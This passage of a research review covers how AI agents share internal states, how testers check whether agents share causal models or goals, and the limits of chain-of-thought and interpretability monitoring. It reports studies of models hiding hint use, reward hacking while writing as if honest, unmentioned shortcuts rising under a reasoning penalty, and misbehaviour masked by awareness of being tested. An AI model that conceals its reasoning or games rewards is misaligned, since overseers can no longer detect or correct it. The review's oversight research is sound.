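The main test paired an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 sharer with a half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 receiver. On MMLU-Redux, the receiver scored 37.45 per cent alone, 78.04 per cent with the right messages and 36.40 per cent with mismatched ones. Almost all of the difference between right and mismatched messages came from the right ones helping, because mismatched ones lowered the receiver's score by only about a point.

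The sharer alone scored 75.04 per cent, so much of the improvement comes from a weak model learning to pass on a strong model's answer. But the receiver also corrected 24.1 per cent of the sharer's mistakes on ARC-Challenge, and changed only 1.1 per cent of its right answers to wrong ones. Sending the same drafts as text gave 72.05 per cent on MMLU-Redux, six points less than sending the states. The states may contain information missing from the text, or training may have taught the receiver to make better use of the sharer.

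Across 35 tests in which both models saw the question, the system gain averaged 24.24 points and the pairing gain 25.65. Stronger sharers now helped. Scores on MMLU-Redux rose from 46.11 per cent with the smallest sharer to 78.04 per cent with the largest. When Wu and colleagues kept the design but sent the states for the question instead of those for the draft, the pairing gain with a 1.7-billion-parameter sharer fell from 28.23 points to 0.09. This suggests that Cache-to-Cache's problem comes largely from which states it sends.

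A positive pairing gain doesn't show that communication is worthwhile, because the receiver may still do better with no messages. In one test, the smallest sharer and the receiver each held half of the evidence for a question. The receiver was right 32.28 per cent of the time alone, 21.91 per cent with the right messages and 14.47 per cent with mismatched ones, so the pairing gain was 7.44 points. Over 14 tests with divided evidence, the average system gain was only 2.51 points.

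### What the receiver takes on

Draft-KV shows that a receiver can use what a sharer has just computed about a question. Both models' weights stay unchanged, so sharing states on one case doesn't give them the same causal model for the next. Suppose a sharer wrongly concludes that the machine's warning lamp is making it hot, and passes on its states. The receiver may accept the conclusion, since Fu and colleagues found that a sharer's misunderstanding can mislead a receiver. But if an electrician then cuts the lamp's wire, the receiver will work out what happens using its own weights and whatever its cache contains.

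Thought Communication, a method from 2025, comes closer to identifying what agents have in common. As Wu and colleagues describe it, the method separates the factors behind agents' internal states into shared and private ones, and uses this division to organise what the agents exchange. For two robots repairing a machine, the machine's temperature might be a shared factor and one robot's battery charge a private one. This could spare agents from sending each other what they already represent. However, agents may still disagree about a shared factor, as when both robots represent how urgent a repair is but one considers it more urgent than the other does.

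None of these experiments shows that a receiver takes on the sharer's goals. The closest is a test in which Jin and colleagues hid an extra instruction, to answer in Chinese, in the middle of a long text. The model followed it 73.3 per cent of the time when it received the text as a cache, and 15.6 per cent when it received it as words. A cache can therefore preserve an instruction that the receiver would otherwise miss. But following one instruction is different from sharing the sender's priorities, and the receiver no longer has the instruction once the cache is gone.

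Models might still pass on preferences unintentionally, as in subliminal learning. For example, if a model is told to love cats, its states may contain traces of that preference. A designer could test for this by giving the sharer a preference, having it pass on states about something unrelated, and then asking the receiver to make a choice that the preference would affect.

### Speed and a readable record

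The clearest advantage of latent communication is speed. In one of Fu and colleagues' comparisons, exchanging text took 1,596 milliseconds per question, mostly for the sharer to write 80 tokens. Cache-to-Cache took 445 milliseconds, including 90 to combine the caches. Draft-KV loses much of this advantage because its sharer must write a draft first.

Internal states are also large. Chen and colleagues estimate that each of their messages takes up 27 to 30 megabytes, compared with 3 to 4 kilobytes for text. Sending each message over a one-gigabit-per-second connection would take about a quarter of a second, so the method suits models in the same data centre better than models far apart. Each adapter works for only one pair of models in one direction, so ten models that all communicated directly would need 90 adapters, and every model that joined would require new ones.

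The more serious drawback is that people can't read the messages. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that natural language makes it easier to check what agents tell each other, and Liu and colleagues leave the interpretation of their latent messages to future work. Fu and colleagues suggest that sending states without text could improve privacy, but it would also hide the exchange from whoever supervises the team. An auditor can search text for a false claim or a promise that an agent later broke, although text is an incomplete record because a model's stated reasoning may leave out what drove its answer.

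A company that runs the whole team could use caches to pass on long documents and intermediate results, but require agents to put goals, decisions and commitments in writing. This would preserve most of the speed gain for the longest messages. With Draft-KV, the company could also save the sharer's drafts, though nobody could be sure the receiver had relied only on their text.

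## Testing from behaviour whether agents share a model or goal

Suppose two agents give the same answer in all 300 trials. If they disagreed in 1 per cent of cases, this would happen only about 5 per cent of the time, because 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. A tester can therefore be 95 per cent confident that they disagree in at most about 1 per cent of cases. But this holds only for cases drawn in the same way as the trials. If one case in a thousand involves an intervention, such as a technician setting off an alarm by hand, there is a 74 per cent chance that the 300 trials include none. The 1 per cent limit therefore does not apply at a site where interventions are common.

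Ten times as many trials would lower the bound to 0.1 per cent, but the same restriction would apply. Testers can learn much more by changing the agents' environment or goals.

### What success under many changes implies

Richens and Everitt prove that an approximate causal model can be inferred from an agent's low regret under many changes to its environment. These changes are interventions on the environment's variables, such as fixing a variable's value or shifting it by a constant, and random mixtures of such interventions. The agent knows which change has taken place but can't retrain.

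The proof relies on the mixtures. Suppose a robot decides whether to call an engineer. Calling costs 70, and a machine that overheats with no engineer present costs 100, so the robot should call if the chance of overheating is above 0.7. A tester wants to know x, the robot's estimate of that chance when somebody shuts the air vent. The tester announces a lottery: with probability q a technician will shut the vent, and otherwise the technician will heat the machine until it overheats. The robot can't see which happens, so its estimate of the chance of overheating is

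qx + (1 − q)

At q = 0, the robot calls. If the tester raises q and the robot stops calling at q = 0.5, then 0.5x + 0.5 = 0.7, so x = 0.4. Simply shutting the vent would have shown only that x is below 0.7. If x is above 0.7, the robot never stops calling, and the tester has to combine the shut vent with an intervention that prevents overheating.

Repeating this for other variables recovers the causal graph and its probabilities, even for variables the agent never observes. If the agent's regret is small, errors in the recovered result grow in proportion to it, and weak causal links may be missing from the graph.

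The method covers only variables that affect the agent's utility, and the tester has to know that utility (here, the costs of 70 and 100). It can also fail in a few finely balanced environments. The main difficulty is that the theorem assumes low regret under every mixture of these interventions, and nobody can test them all. Richens and Everitt expect agents that are robust to fewer changes to reveal a less complete model.

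### Recovering a world model from an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues vary the agent's goals instead of its environment. Their theorem assumes that:

- the environment has a finite number of states, at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities, and every state is reachable from every other
- the agent sees the whole state and doesn't choose at random
- for every goal made up of at most n sub-goals, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. The number n is the goal's depth.

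Suppose a robot knows that tightening a certain bolt works with probability 0.7, and a tester wants to find this number using the extraction algorithm.

1. The tester offers the robot two goals and lets it pursue either. It can press a left button and then tighten the bolt ten times with at most k successes, or press a right button and then tighten it ten times with more than k successes. The bolt goes back to its starting state before each attempt.
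2. The tester starts with a low k and raises it until the robot presses the left button.
3. If this happens at k*, the estimate is (k* − ½)/10.

The chance of more than six successes is 0.65, and the chance of more than seven is 0.38. The robot therefore switches at k = 7, which gives an estimate of 0.65. With 100 attempts, it would switch at 70, which would give an estimate of 0.695. An agent with δ = 0.5 might switch at 6, 7 or 8 in the ten-attempt test, so the estimate could range from 0.55 to 0.75.

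Richens and colleagues state the error bound as

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

where P is the true transition probability and P̂ the estimate. Ten attempts make a goal of depth 21, since each attempt has two sub-goals and the button press adds one. For P = 0.7 and a perfect agent, the bound is 0.145 at that depth and 0.046 at depth 201. Rare events are harder. For P = 0.01 at depth 201, the bound is about 0.01, so the guarantee allows an estimate of zero. If the rare event is a fire, this is a serious gap.

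The theorem has an exception for agents that plan only one step ahead. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely. A robot that picks the better of two wrenches makes the same choice whether their chances of working are 0.9 and 0.8 or 0.2 and 0.1. Richens and colleagues proved that a tester can't narrow down any transition probability from the choices of a perfect one-step agent. A long series of one-step tasks therefore can't show that two agents share a world model, unless the tester also varies the environment, as in the lottery.

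A simpler version of the algorithm was tested on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee. Even so, with goals of depth 50, the average error was 0.157 for agents trained on 500 steps of experience and 0.034 for those trained on 10,000. The algorithm saw only the agents' choices, but this was a favourable case because the agents planned with an explicit learned model.

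Language-model agents usually behave somewhat randomly and see only part of their environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to such agents, provided δ is below one half. The extension to partly hidden environments is weaker than it sounds, because it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. The goals refer to the hidden states, which the agent can reach by moving at random for as long as it takes. Cifuentes notes that a penalty for taking too long might make the result false, and that an agent whose goals were only about its own observations wouldn't need to know the underlying world.

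The procedure also requires many questions. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 combinations of state, action and outcome. With 100 attempts per combination, an efficient search needs about seven questions for each, or 14,000 in total. Nobody could list all the states for an agent that edits a large codebase.

### What two successful agents must share

The error bounds also limit how far two successful agents' models can differ. If the probability recovered from each agent is within ε of the true one, the two recovered probabilities are within 2ε of each other. In the bolt example at depth 201, the estimates recovered from two perfect agents could differ by at most 0.092. Two agents that both succeed across enough interventions must therefore have nearly the same causal model of the parts of the world that affect their success.

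Each agent's goal determines which parts matter. If one robot's reward depends on preventing overheating and another's on finishing orders before the shift ends, the argument covers only the variables that affect both rewards. The argument also doesn't show that the robots share a goal. Richens and Everitt proved that an accurate causal model is enough to do well at any goal defined over its variables, so two robots with the same model could pursue opposite goals.

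Failure is harder to interpret than success, because an agent with a good model may still plan badly. Testers should also score the agents against what happens, because two agents with the same false model will agree with each other but do badly under some interventions.

### Choosing interventions that separate rival models

Testing every intervention is impossible, but a tester can list the models an agent might plausibly hold and look for an intervention where those models lead to different choices. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives an example in which a medical AI chooses between two treatments for a disease that blood pressure also affects. Two causal models fit all the observations of treatments, blood pressure and recovery, but they make different predictions for patients who take a separate drug that holds their blood pressure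 at a healthy level.

| Patients | Model | Recover with A | Recover with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Both | 40% | 60% |
| Taking the second drug | Model 1 | 20% | 80% |
| Taking the second drug | Model 2 | 80% | 40% |

An AI using either model chooses B for ordinary patients, so 300 such trials give no evidence about which model it has. With a patient on the second drug, one choice is enough to identify the model if the AI always follows it. If the AI follows its model only 90 per cent of the time, a choice of A changes even odds to 9 to 1 in favour of model 2, and a second choice of A makes them 81 to 1. To compare two agents, the tester can give both the same few patients.

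This works only if the list of candidate models includes the right one. Bellot and colleagues avoid needing such a list by calculating what the observations imply across all compatible models. In their example, B's advantage over A for patients on the second drug could be anything from −0.4 to 0.8 according to the AI's model, so neither choice can be ruled out. Observing the AI in more environments can narrow this range, but the range is wider when the AI's goal is unknown. If the AI pursues its own notion of health, which counts at least 90 per cent of recovered patients as healthy, the range becomes −0.64 to 0.82. If nothing connects the AI's notion of health to recovery, the range is −1 to 1, which covers every possible value.

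The range is just as wide if the AI knows that something about blood pressure has changed but not what. A tester therefore has to tell both agents exactly what the intervention is. Otherwise, agents with the same causal model may choose differently because they guessed differently about the change.

### Predicting a partner's answers

A tester can ask about interventions that are too dangerous or expensive to carry out. Counterfactual simulatability measures whether an explanation helps an observer predict a model's answers to what-if questions. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) gives the example of a model that says dolphins swim because all aquatic animals swim. An observer would expect it to say that starfish swim too. If it says they don't, the explanation has misled the observer about the model, even though the answer about dolphins was right.

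Jain and Khurana propose using such predictions to measure shared understanding in human-AI teams. For two AI agents, a tester could separately ask both the same what-if questions and have each predict the other's answers. An agent can predict correctly without agreeing, as when a robot knows that its partner wrongly thinks a warning lamp causes overheating.

| | Same answers | Different answers |
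|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | The agents agree and can rely on it | The agents disagree but can plan around it |
| Wrong predictions | The agents agree without knowing it | The agents disagree without knowing it |

An agent that assumes its partner thinks as it does will also predict the partner correctly whenever the two agree. As a control, the tester can check whether the agent's predictions fit this partner better than they fit a different one, as with the pairing gain for internal messages.

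The evidence so far comes from observers predicting a model, not from partners predicting each other. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, had 28 people predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions, first without its explanations and then with them. Accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent, while average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. Some questions changed an assumption, for example by asking what would follow if a country had a president instead of a king. These were the most like interventions, and accuracy on them was 36 per cent without explanations and 40 per cent with them, both below the 50 per cent expected from guessing, though there were only 100 such questions.

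Language models seemed to benefit more. Explanations raised a weaker model's accuracy at the same task by about 30 percentage points and a stronger one's by about 15. Some of this gain probably came from the models guessing more often, since they could decline to predict an answer. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) found no correlation between how plausible explanations seemed and how well they helped people predict a model's answers.

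### Testing goals with a few questions

Goals need a different kind of test, because agents with the same causal model can want different things. *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) asks how few questions can establish that a robot's behaviour is optimal by a person's standards. It suggests that the same approach could check whether two robots can work together.

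They assume that the robot acts rationally and that both parties' rewards are weighted sums of the same features. Suppose the features are the number of parts made and the minutes a machine spends overheating, and that robot 1 gives them weights of 1 and −5. It has three plans.

| Plan | Parts | Minutes overheating | Value to robot 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Slow | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Idle | 0 | 0 | 0 |

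Robot 2's weights are w₁ and w₂. It prefers slow to fast if 6w₁ > 10w₁ + 2w₂, and slow to idle if 6w₁ > 0. The tester can therefore find out with two questions whether robot 2 will choose the same plan as robot 1, without learning its exact weights, which could be 1 and −3 or 1 and −100. So checking a goal can take far fewer questions than learning it.

Watching what a robot does isn't enough for an exact test. A robot whose weights are all zero considers every plan equally good, so it might choose a slow plan today and a fast one tomorrow. Asking which plans it prefers would reveal this, because it has no preference between any two.

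In a small grid world with a goal and water to avoid, Brown and colleagues needed only two preference questions to test for alignment. In a driving simulation with a simulated person, one six-question test classified every robot correctly. A pilot test built from real people's preferences was 72 per cent accurate. That figure is a better guide to how the method would work when nobody can write down the goal exactly.

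A difference in goals can still appear when the environment changes, as with the repair robot's hidden preference for quick patches. If the fast plan overheated the machine for only one minute, robot 1 would keep to the slow plan, but a robot that had passed the test with weights of 1 and −3 would switch to the fast one.

Brown and colleagues proved that two queries can test alignment, to within a chosen tolerance, across every environment with the same states and reward. However, each query requires the robot's entire policy in a specially built environment, so the test needs much more information than two ordinary questions would provide. The method also depends on honest answers. A language-model agent has no list of reward weights to consult, and its answers about hypothetical plans may not match its actions.

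### Comparing written causal graphs

If both agents write down their causal models, a tester can compare the graphs directly. One measure that Jain and Khurana suggest is structural Hamming distance, the number of links one has to add, remove or reverse to turn one graph into the other. (Some versions count a reversal as two changes.) Take these two graphs:

- Agent 1: X → Y → Z
- Agent 2: X → Y and X → Z

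Both contain X → Y. Turning the first into the second requires removing Y → Z and adding X → Z, so the distance is 2.

Suppose a motor with a worn bearing is running hot and being damaged. Two agents both expect a new bearing to protect the motor. Agent 1 also expects a cooling fan to protect it, because it believes the heat does the damage, while agent 2 expects the fan to make no difference. If agent 2 is right, a team that follows agent 1 and buys only a fan will still lose the motor.

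In a graph with 200 links, these two changes would look trivial. Twenty differences about what affects the paint's colour would give a distance ten times as large but might do no harm. The distance also ignores the strength and direction of effects. Two agents whose graphs both link a valve to the pressure in a tank can be at a distance of zero even if one believes that opening the valve lowers the pressure and the other believes that it raises it.

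A list of the differing links is more useful than a count of them, because it shows which interventions to try. Here, a tester could cool the motor, leave the worn bearing in place, and see which agent still asks for a spare motor. If agent 1 asks for one, its written graph probably doesn't guide its decisions.

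## Checking stated reasoning and internal activity

Behavioural tests show only how an agent responds to its inputs. A designer who hosts the agents can also read the reasoning they write before answering and inspect the intermediate values their networks compute. Either might reveal an agent's false causal model before it leads to an accident.

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) distinguish three easily confused properties of stated reasoning in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*. Reasoning is visible if someone can read it, faithful if it reflects the computation behind the answer, and monitorable if a reader can use it to detect a particular problem. Evidence that reasoning has one of these properties doesn't establish that it has the others.

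### Planting a hint

Nobody has a complete account of a model's computation to compare with its stated reasoning, so researchers introduce an influence they control. Young (2026) did this in *Lie to Me* with 12 open-weight reasoning models and 498 multiple-choice questions.

1. The model answers a question without a hint.
2. It answers again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as C.
3. If it switches to C, the hint counts as having influenced it.
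4. Another language model judges whether the stated reasoning acknowledges relying on the hint.

The faithfulness rate is then

faithfulness = influenced answers that acknowledge the hint / all influenced answers

Hints changed 10,276 answers, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of these cases. The rate for individual models ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent, with no strong relationship to model size. A second method searched for telltale phrases and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three language models. It gave an overall acknowledgement rate of 82.6 per cent.

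| Hint | Single judge | Phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| "You chose C in an earlier conversation" | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes it is C | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Hidden data tags give C as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects C | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone broke into the answer key and found C | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The two methods differ by 43 points on the professor hint. A phrase search counts any mention of the professor, while the single judge had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the professor's opinion.

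In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues had reported much lower rates, 25 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. Young's rate for DeepSeek-R1 was higher, at 74.8 per cent, probably in part because Young's hints were more explicit. A faithfulness rate therefore depends on the test as well as the model, and two agents' rates are comparable only if the test was the same.

Young also found that the models acknowledged hints far more often in their reasoning than in their final answers. A rough keyword count put the rate at about 87.5 per cent in the reasoning and 28.6 per cent in the answers. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in 93 per cent of its reasoning but never in its answers. An agent that receives only its partner's finished messages, as under A2A, would miss most of these acknowledgements.

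*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserts the influence into the model's own reasoning instead. In one example, the inserted thought is that the model should leave out Einstein because pseudo-scientific groups have co-opted his name. Such thoughts affect the output, but the models don't report their influence. In teams whose agents continue from each other's reasoning, an agent might likewise not report which inherited thought influenced it.

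### What an omission proves

A model that doesn't mention a hint may still have described the rest of its reasoning accurately. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that any short text about a network's computation has to be selective. They took reasoning that had failed the hint test because it didn't mention the hint, and replaced it with three dots. In one setting this changed the answer 60 per cent of the time, so the text had contributed to the answer.

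They also sampled many answers to each question. With the professor hint, at least one of 16 attempts by Gemma 3 4B acknowledged the hint almost 90 per cent of the time. Zaman and Srivastava take this as a sign that the stated reasoning is incomplete rather than unfaithful. This is less reassuring for a monitor, who usually reads only one attempt. If each attempt has a 0.13 probability of mentioning the hint, the probability that at least one of 16 does so is 1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89, but a monitor who reads one attempt would see no mention of it 87 per cent of the time. When the hint was in hidden data tags, extra attempts hardly increased the chance of an acknowledgement.

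Hint tests also detect only some failures. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, match each way of being unfaithful to a test:

- A model may settle on an answer and then write a justification for it, which hint tests can reveal.
- Writing may help a model compute even though the words don't describe the computation. Testers can alter the reasoning and check whether the answers get worse as expected.
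- A model may hide information in its choice of words. Testers can paraphrase the reasoning and see whether performance drops.

Reasoning is harder to hide when the model needs to write it down to solve the task. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) replicated this effect across eleven models. However, nobody had told those models to conceal anything, and the paper warns that they may no longer reveal their reasoning after being trained against a monitor.

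Recent models also need less written reasoning. Davies and Bearman report that OpenAI found a "substantial decrease" in monitorability in GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, and that the model can complete many more tasks without any written reasoning. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is also much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

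Even complete reasoning helps only a reader who can judge it. Li and colleagues had a jury of three language models assess other models' analyses of possible security flaws. The jurors saw the code, the reasoning, the final answer and a reference answer. On DeepSeek-14B's analyses, they chose the right label (correct, partially correct or incorrect) 42 per cent of the time, while always choosing "correct" would have been right 53 per cent of the time. Across the three models assessed, they labelled only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. Agents that check each other's reasoning may be just as lenient.

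### When training rewards the text

Stated reasoning is most useful as evidence when training has put no pressure on it. At Google, a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning as well. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, report that open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61 per cent, while the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Google gives this as a reason for not penalising what its models write in their reasoning.

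Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes further details from Google's safety report about this run, which was small and did not produce a released model. The 61 per cent figure refers to words associated with shortcuts, while features of the solutions associated with shortcuts became 26 per cent more common. If shortcuts themselves rose by that much, every 100 at the start would have become 126 by the end. Shortcuts the reasoning did not mention would have risen from about 11 to 46, while acknowledged ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. A monitor that counted suspicious words would have shown a great improvement while the behaviour got worse. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, talk of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the silence.

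The pressure can also be indirect. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes models that learned to cheat on programming tasks for reward. Some were trained with a common penalty that keeps a model's outputs close to those it produced before training. These models still cheated, but wrote as if they were really solving the problem. One plausible explanation is that the original model would have written honest problem-solving text, so the penalty preserved that kind of text without preventing the cheating.

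Training a team to reason alike can run into this problem. Jain and Khurana's objective penalises the distance between partners' world models, but the distance between the texts they write is easiest to measure. Suppose a designer rewards the two maintenance robots whenever their written explanations of the lamp match. Robot 2 can learn to write what robot 1 writes without changing how it decides, because both robots' beliefs earn the same task reward until somebody cuts the wire.

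Google's result concerns a single model, so applying it to teams is an extrapolation. But the reward in this example acts directly on the text, as Google's penalty did. It seems safer to leave the explanations out of the reward and train on the results of interventions instead, so that the explanations can still serve as evidence of whether the robots have come to agree.

### Comparing two models' representations

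A designer who distrusts the text can compare what happens inside the networks. One standard measure is linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Simon Kornblith and colleagues introduced in 2019. The designer gives both models the same inputs and records the activations at one layer of each. These go into two tables, X and Y, with a row for each input, and the designer subtracts each column's average. Then

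CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. In effect, CKA measures whether the two models treat the same inputs as similar to each other. It is 1 if one set of activations is just a rotated or rescaled version of the other, and 0 if the two sets are uncorrelated. The layers can have different widths.

For example, take four machines, one for each combination of hot or cool and loud or quiet. Model A represents each machine with two numbers, one for heat and one for noise, each either 1 or −1. Model B uses the same two numbers in the opposite order, so its CKA with A is 1. Model C represents only heat, and its CKA with A is 0.71.

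Now suppose model A shuts down hot machines to protect them, while model B shuts down cool ones and runs hot ones until they fail. Both must represent which machines are hot, so their CKA is still 1. The difference in their goals lies in how later layers use that information.

Comparing every layer wouldn't fully solve this, because a goal may take up very little of a model's activity. Suppose two models represent heat as 10 or −10, and one also has a second number, unrelated to heat, whose value of 1 or −1 decides whether it puts the machine or the schedule first. Their CKA is about 0.99995. Copies of one language model start with nearly identical representations, so a high score between them doesn't show that anyone has aligned their goals. A low score doesn't prove disagreement either, since distilled students can copy a teacher's answers while their internal features differ. CKA also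 can't detect a disagreement about what would happen after a wire is cut if none of the inputs involves a cut wire.

Looking for the specific belief in dispute is usually more informative. A common tool is a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from a model's activations whether some content is present. Li and colleagues trained probes to detect steps in DeepSeek-14B's security reasoning, such as identifying a vulnerability. The probes worked well, but classifiers that used only the text did about as well. The probes might therefore have detected information from the text in the model's context rather than the results of the model's own reasoning.

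To test whether the content affected the answer, the researchers removed the network's activity along one probe's direction. This changed the verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for random directions. The difference is suggestive but just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.051).

### Translating activity into text

Probes find only what researchers thought to look for, but newer tools describe a model's internal activity without a target chosen in advance. One is the Jacobian lens, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe in *Circuits Updates* as reading out the concepts that a model represents at its intermediate layers. It relies on an average over many positions in text, some of which add a lot of noise. Their improved version groups similar activations and mostly discards the groups that give poor readings.

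In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a model together. One turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but its output didn't mention this. Other methods supported these findings.

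The training rewards descriptions that allow accurate reconstruction, whether or not they are truthful or readable. In principle, the two copies could develop a private code, as Hanabi partners do in self-play. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found instead that the descriptions became more informative during training, but an auditor still needs to check each description independently.

One such check is to change a model's internal state and see whether its behaviour changes. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests. When researchers subtracted the internal signal for awareness of being tested, misaligned behaviour appeared in about 8 per cent of cases. Likewise, if two agents both pass a behavioural test, their reasoning might have nothing in common except the belief that they are being tested.

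*Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) checks stated reasoning by using the Jacobian lens to track when relevant concepts appear inside a model as it writes. Its detector identified unfaithful reasoning better than every method it was compared with, on two benchmarks and two models. The paper recommends treating the detector's output as a diagnostic aid rather than as the truth about the model.

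Lindsey explains that Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks completely, but now concentrates on work likely to improve safety within about 18 months. A complete account has proved difficult, while translating the networks' activity into text has proved easier. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools in production, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

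### Can anyone verify a belief now?

Tools like these weaken part of Singh's argument that outsiders can't verify an agent's beliefs. Whoever hosts a model can now find evidence of what it represents, even though its code doesn't list its beliefs. A company that runs a whole team of agents could check whether each one represents the fact that a technician set off the alarm by hand, and whether removing that information changes what the agent does.

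It is harder to establish that a representation is a belief. If the words "the lamp causes the heat" appear in a translation of robot 1's activity, robot 1 may believe this, or it may be predicting what robot 2 will do or processing a message from robot 2. Interventions can rule out some of these readings, but they don't always reveal a clear mechanism. In a second case study, Li and colleagues applied seven kinds of internal analysis to models that changed their answers to agree with an authority. None isolated a compact mechanism, though one may still exist. So, as Singh points out, even full knowledge of how an agent is built may not determine a unique set of beliefs.

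The tools also can't be used directly on a partner whose owner refuses access. Davies and Bearman list legitimate reasons for refusing. Competitors could train their own models on raw reasoning, and the reasoning sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. A summary of the reasoning is a poor substitute because it can remove the hesitation and self-correction that a reader needs to judge how confident the model was.

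Davies and Bearman propose giving qualified third parties access instead. Several developers have already shared internal models and their raw reasoning with METR, a non-profit evaluator, under agreed terms. A factory could ask for a similar assessment of its supplier's agent. But the assessment would cover only the version the evaluator saw, and the factory would have to trust that the same version, with the same instructions, was now handling its orders.

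## When a shared model or goal helps a team and when it harms it

Reasoning alike doesn't always make a team of agents better. Agents need compatible assumptions to divide up a job, but they are useful for checking each other's work only if they make different mistakes. Hardly any experiments have compared teams that share a causal model with otherwise identical teams that don't, so most of the evidence is indirect.

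### Shared mistakes

Suppose three agents each diagnose a faulty machine correctly 80 per cent of the time, and the team accepts the majority's diagnosis. If their errors are independent, the probability that at least two of them are right is

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

If three agents are each right 80 per cent of the time and always go wrong on the same machines, their majority is also right 80 per cent of the time, so the second and third agents do not improve accuracy. Their agreement is then no evidence that they are right, as with human teammates whose mental models are similar but inaccurate.

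Language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with the 33 per cent expected if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

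The overlap can be larger in a narrow field. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but voting doesn't identify which one.

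One way to measure this overlap is by the number of independent votes a panel is worth. If n judges' errors have an average correlation of φ, that number is about n / (1 + (n − 1)φ). *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.391 among nine language models, which gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2 votes. All nine were wrong on the same 5.1 per cent of the items. With the same average correlation, a panel of any size would be worth at most 1 / 0.391 ≈ 2.6 votes.

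Correlations between pairs still leave out something important. Suppose three agents answer 100 yes-or-no questions, each gets 20 wrong, and any two of them are both wrong on 10. This can happen in quite different ways:

- All three are wrong on the same 10 questions, and each is also wrong on 10 others by itself. The majority is right on 90 questions.
- Each pair shares a different 10 mistakes. At least one agent is right on every question, but the majority is right on only 70.

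Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, points out that no method of choosing among the agents' answers can be right more often than 1 − β, where β is the share of questions that all of them get wrong. In the example, this limit is 90 per cent in the first case and 100 per cent in the second. Chen gave 330 maths problems to 67 models from 21 providers, and all the models failed on the same 17 problems (5.2 per cent). Predictions of this share based on how often pairs of models fail together were at most 2.6 per cent. Because only 17 problems are involved, the true difference between the actual and predicted shares could be smaller or larger.

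All of these studies compare answers from models that worked separately. They give only indirect evidence about shared reasoning, because two models can reach the same wrong answer in different ways.

### Mixing model families

An obvious remedy is to build the team from different families of models. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why this can disappoint. If two agents accept a false claim with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the probability that both accept it is

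p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

For two agents that each accept 20 per cent of false claims, this comes to 0.04 + 0.16ρ. Gorbett and colleagues used one kind of probe to read models' verdicts from their activations, and found an average correlation of 0.36 within model families and 0.26 across them. In the example, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 would reduce false agreement from 9.8 to 8.2 per cent. Halving each agent's error rate while leaving the correlation at 0.36 would reduce it to 4.2 per cent.

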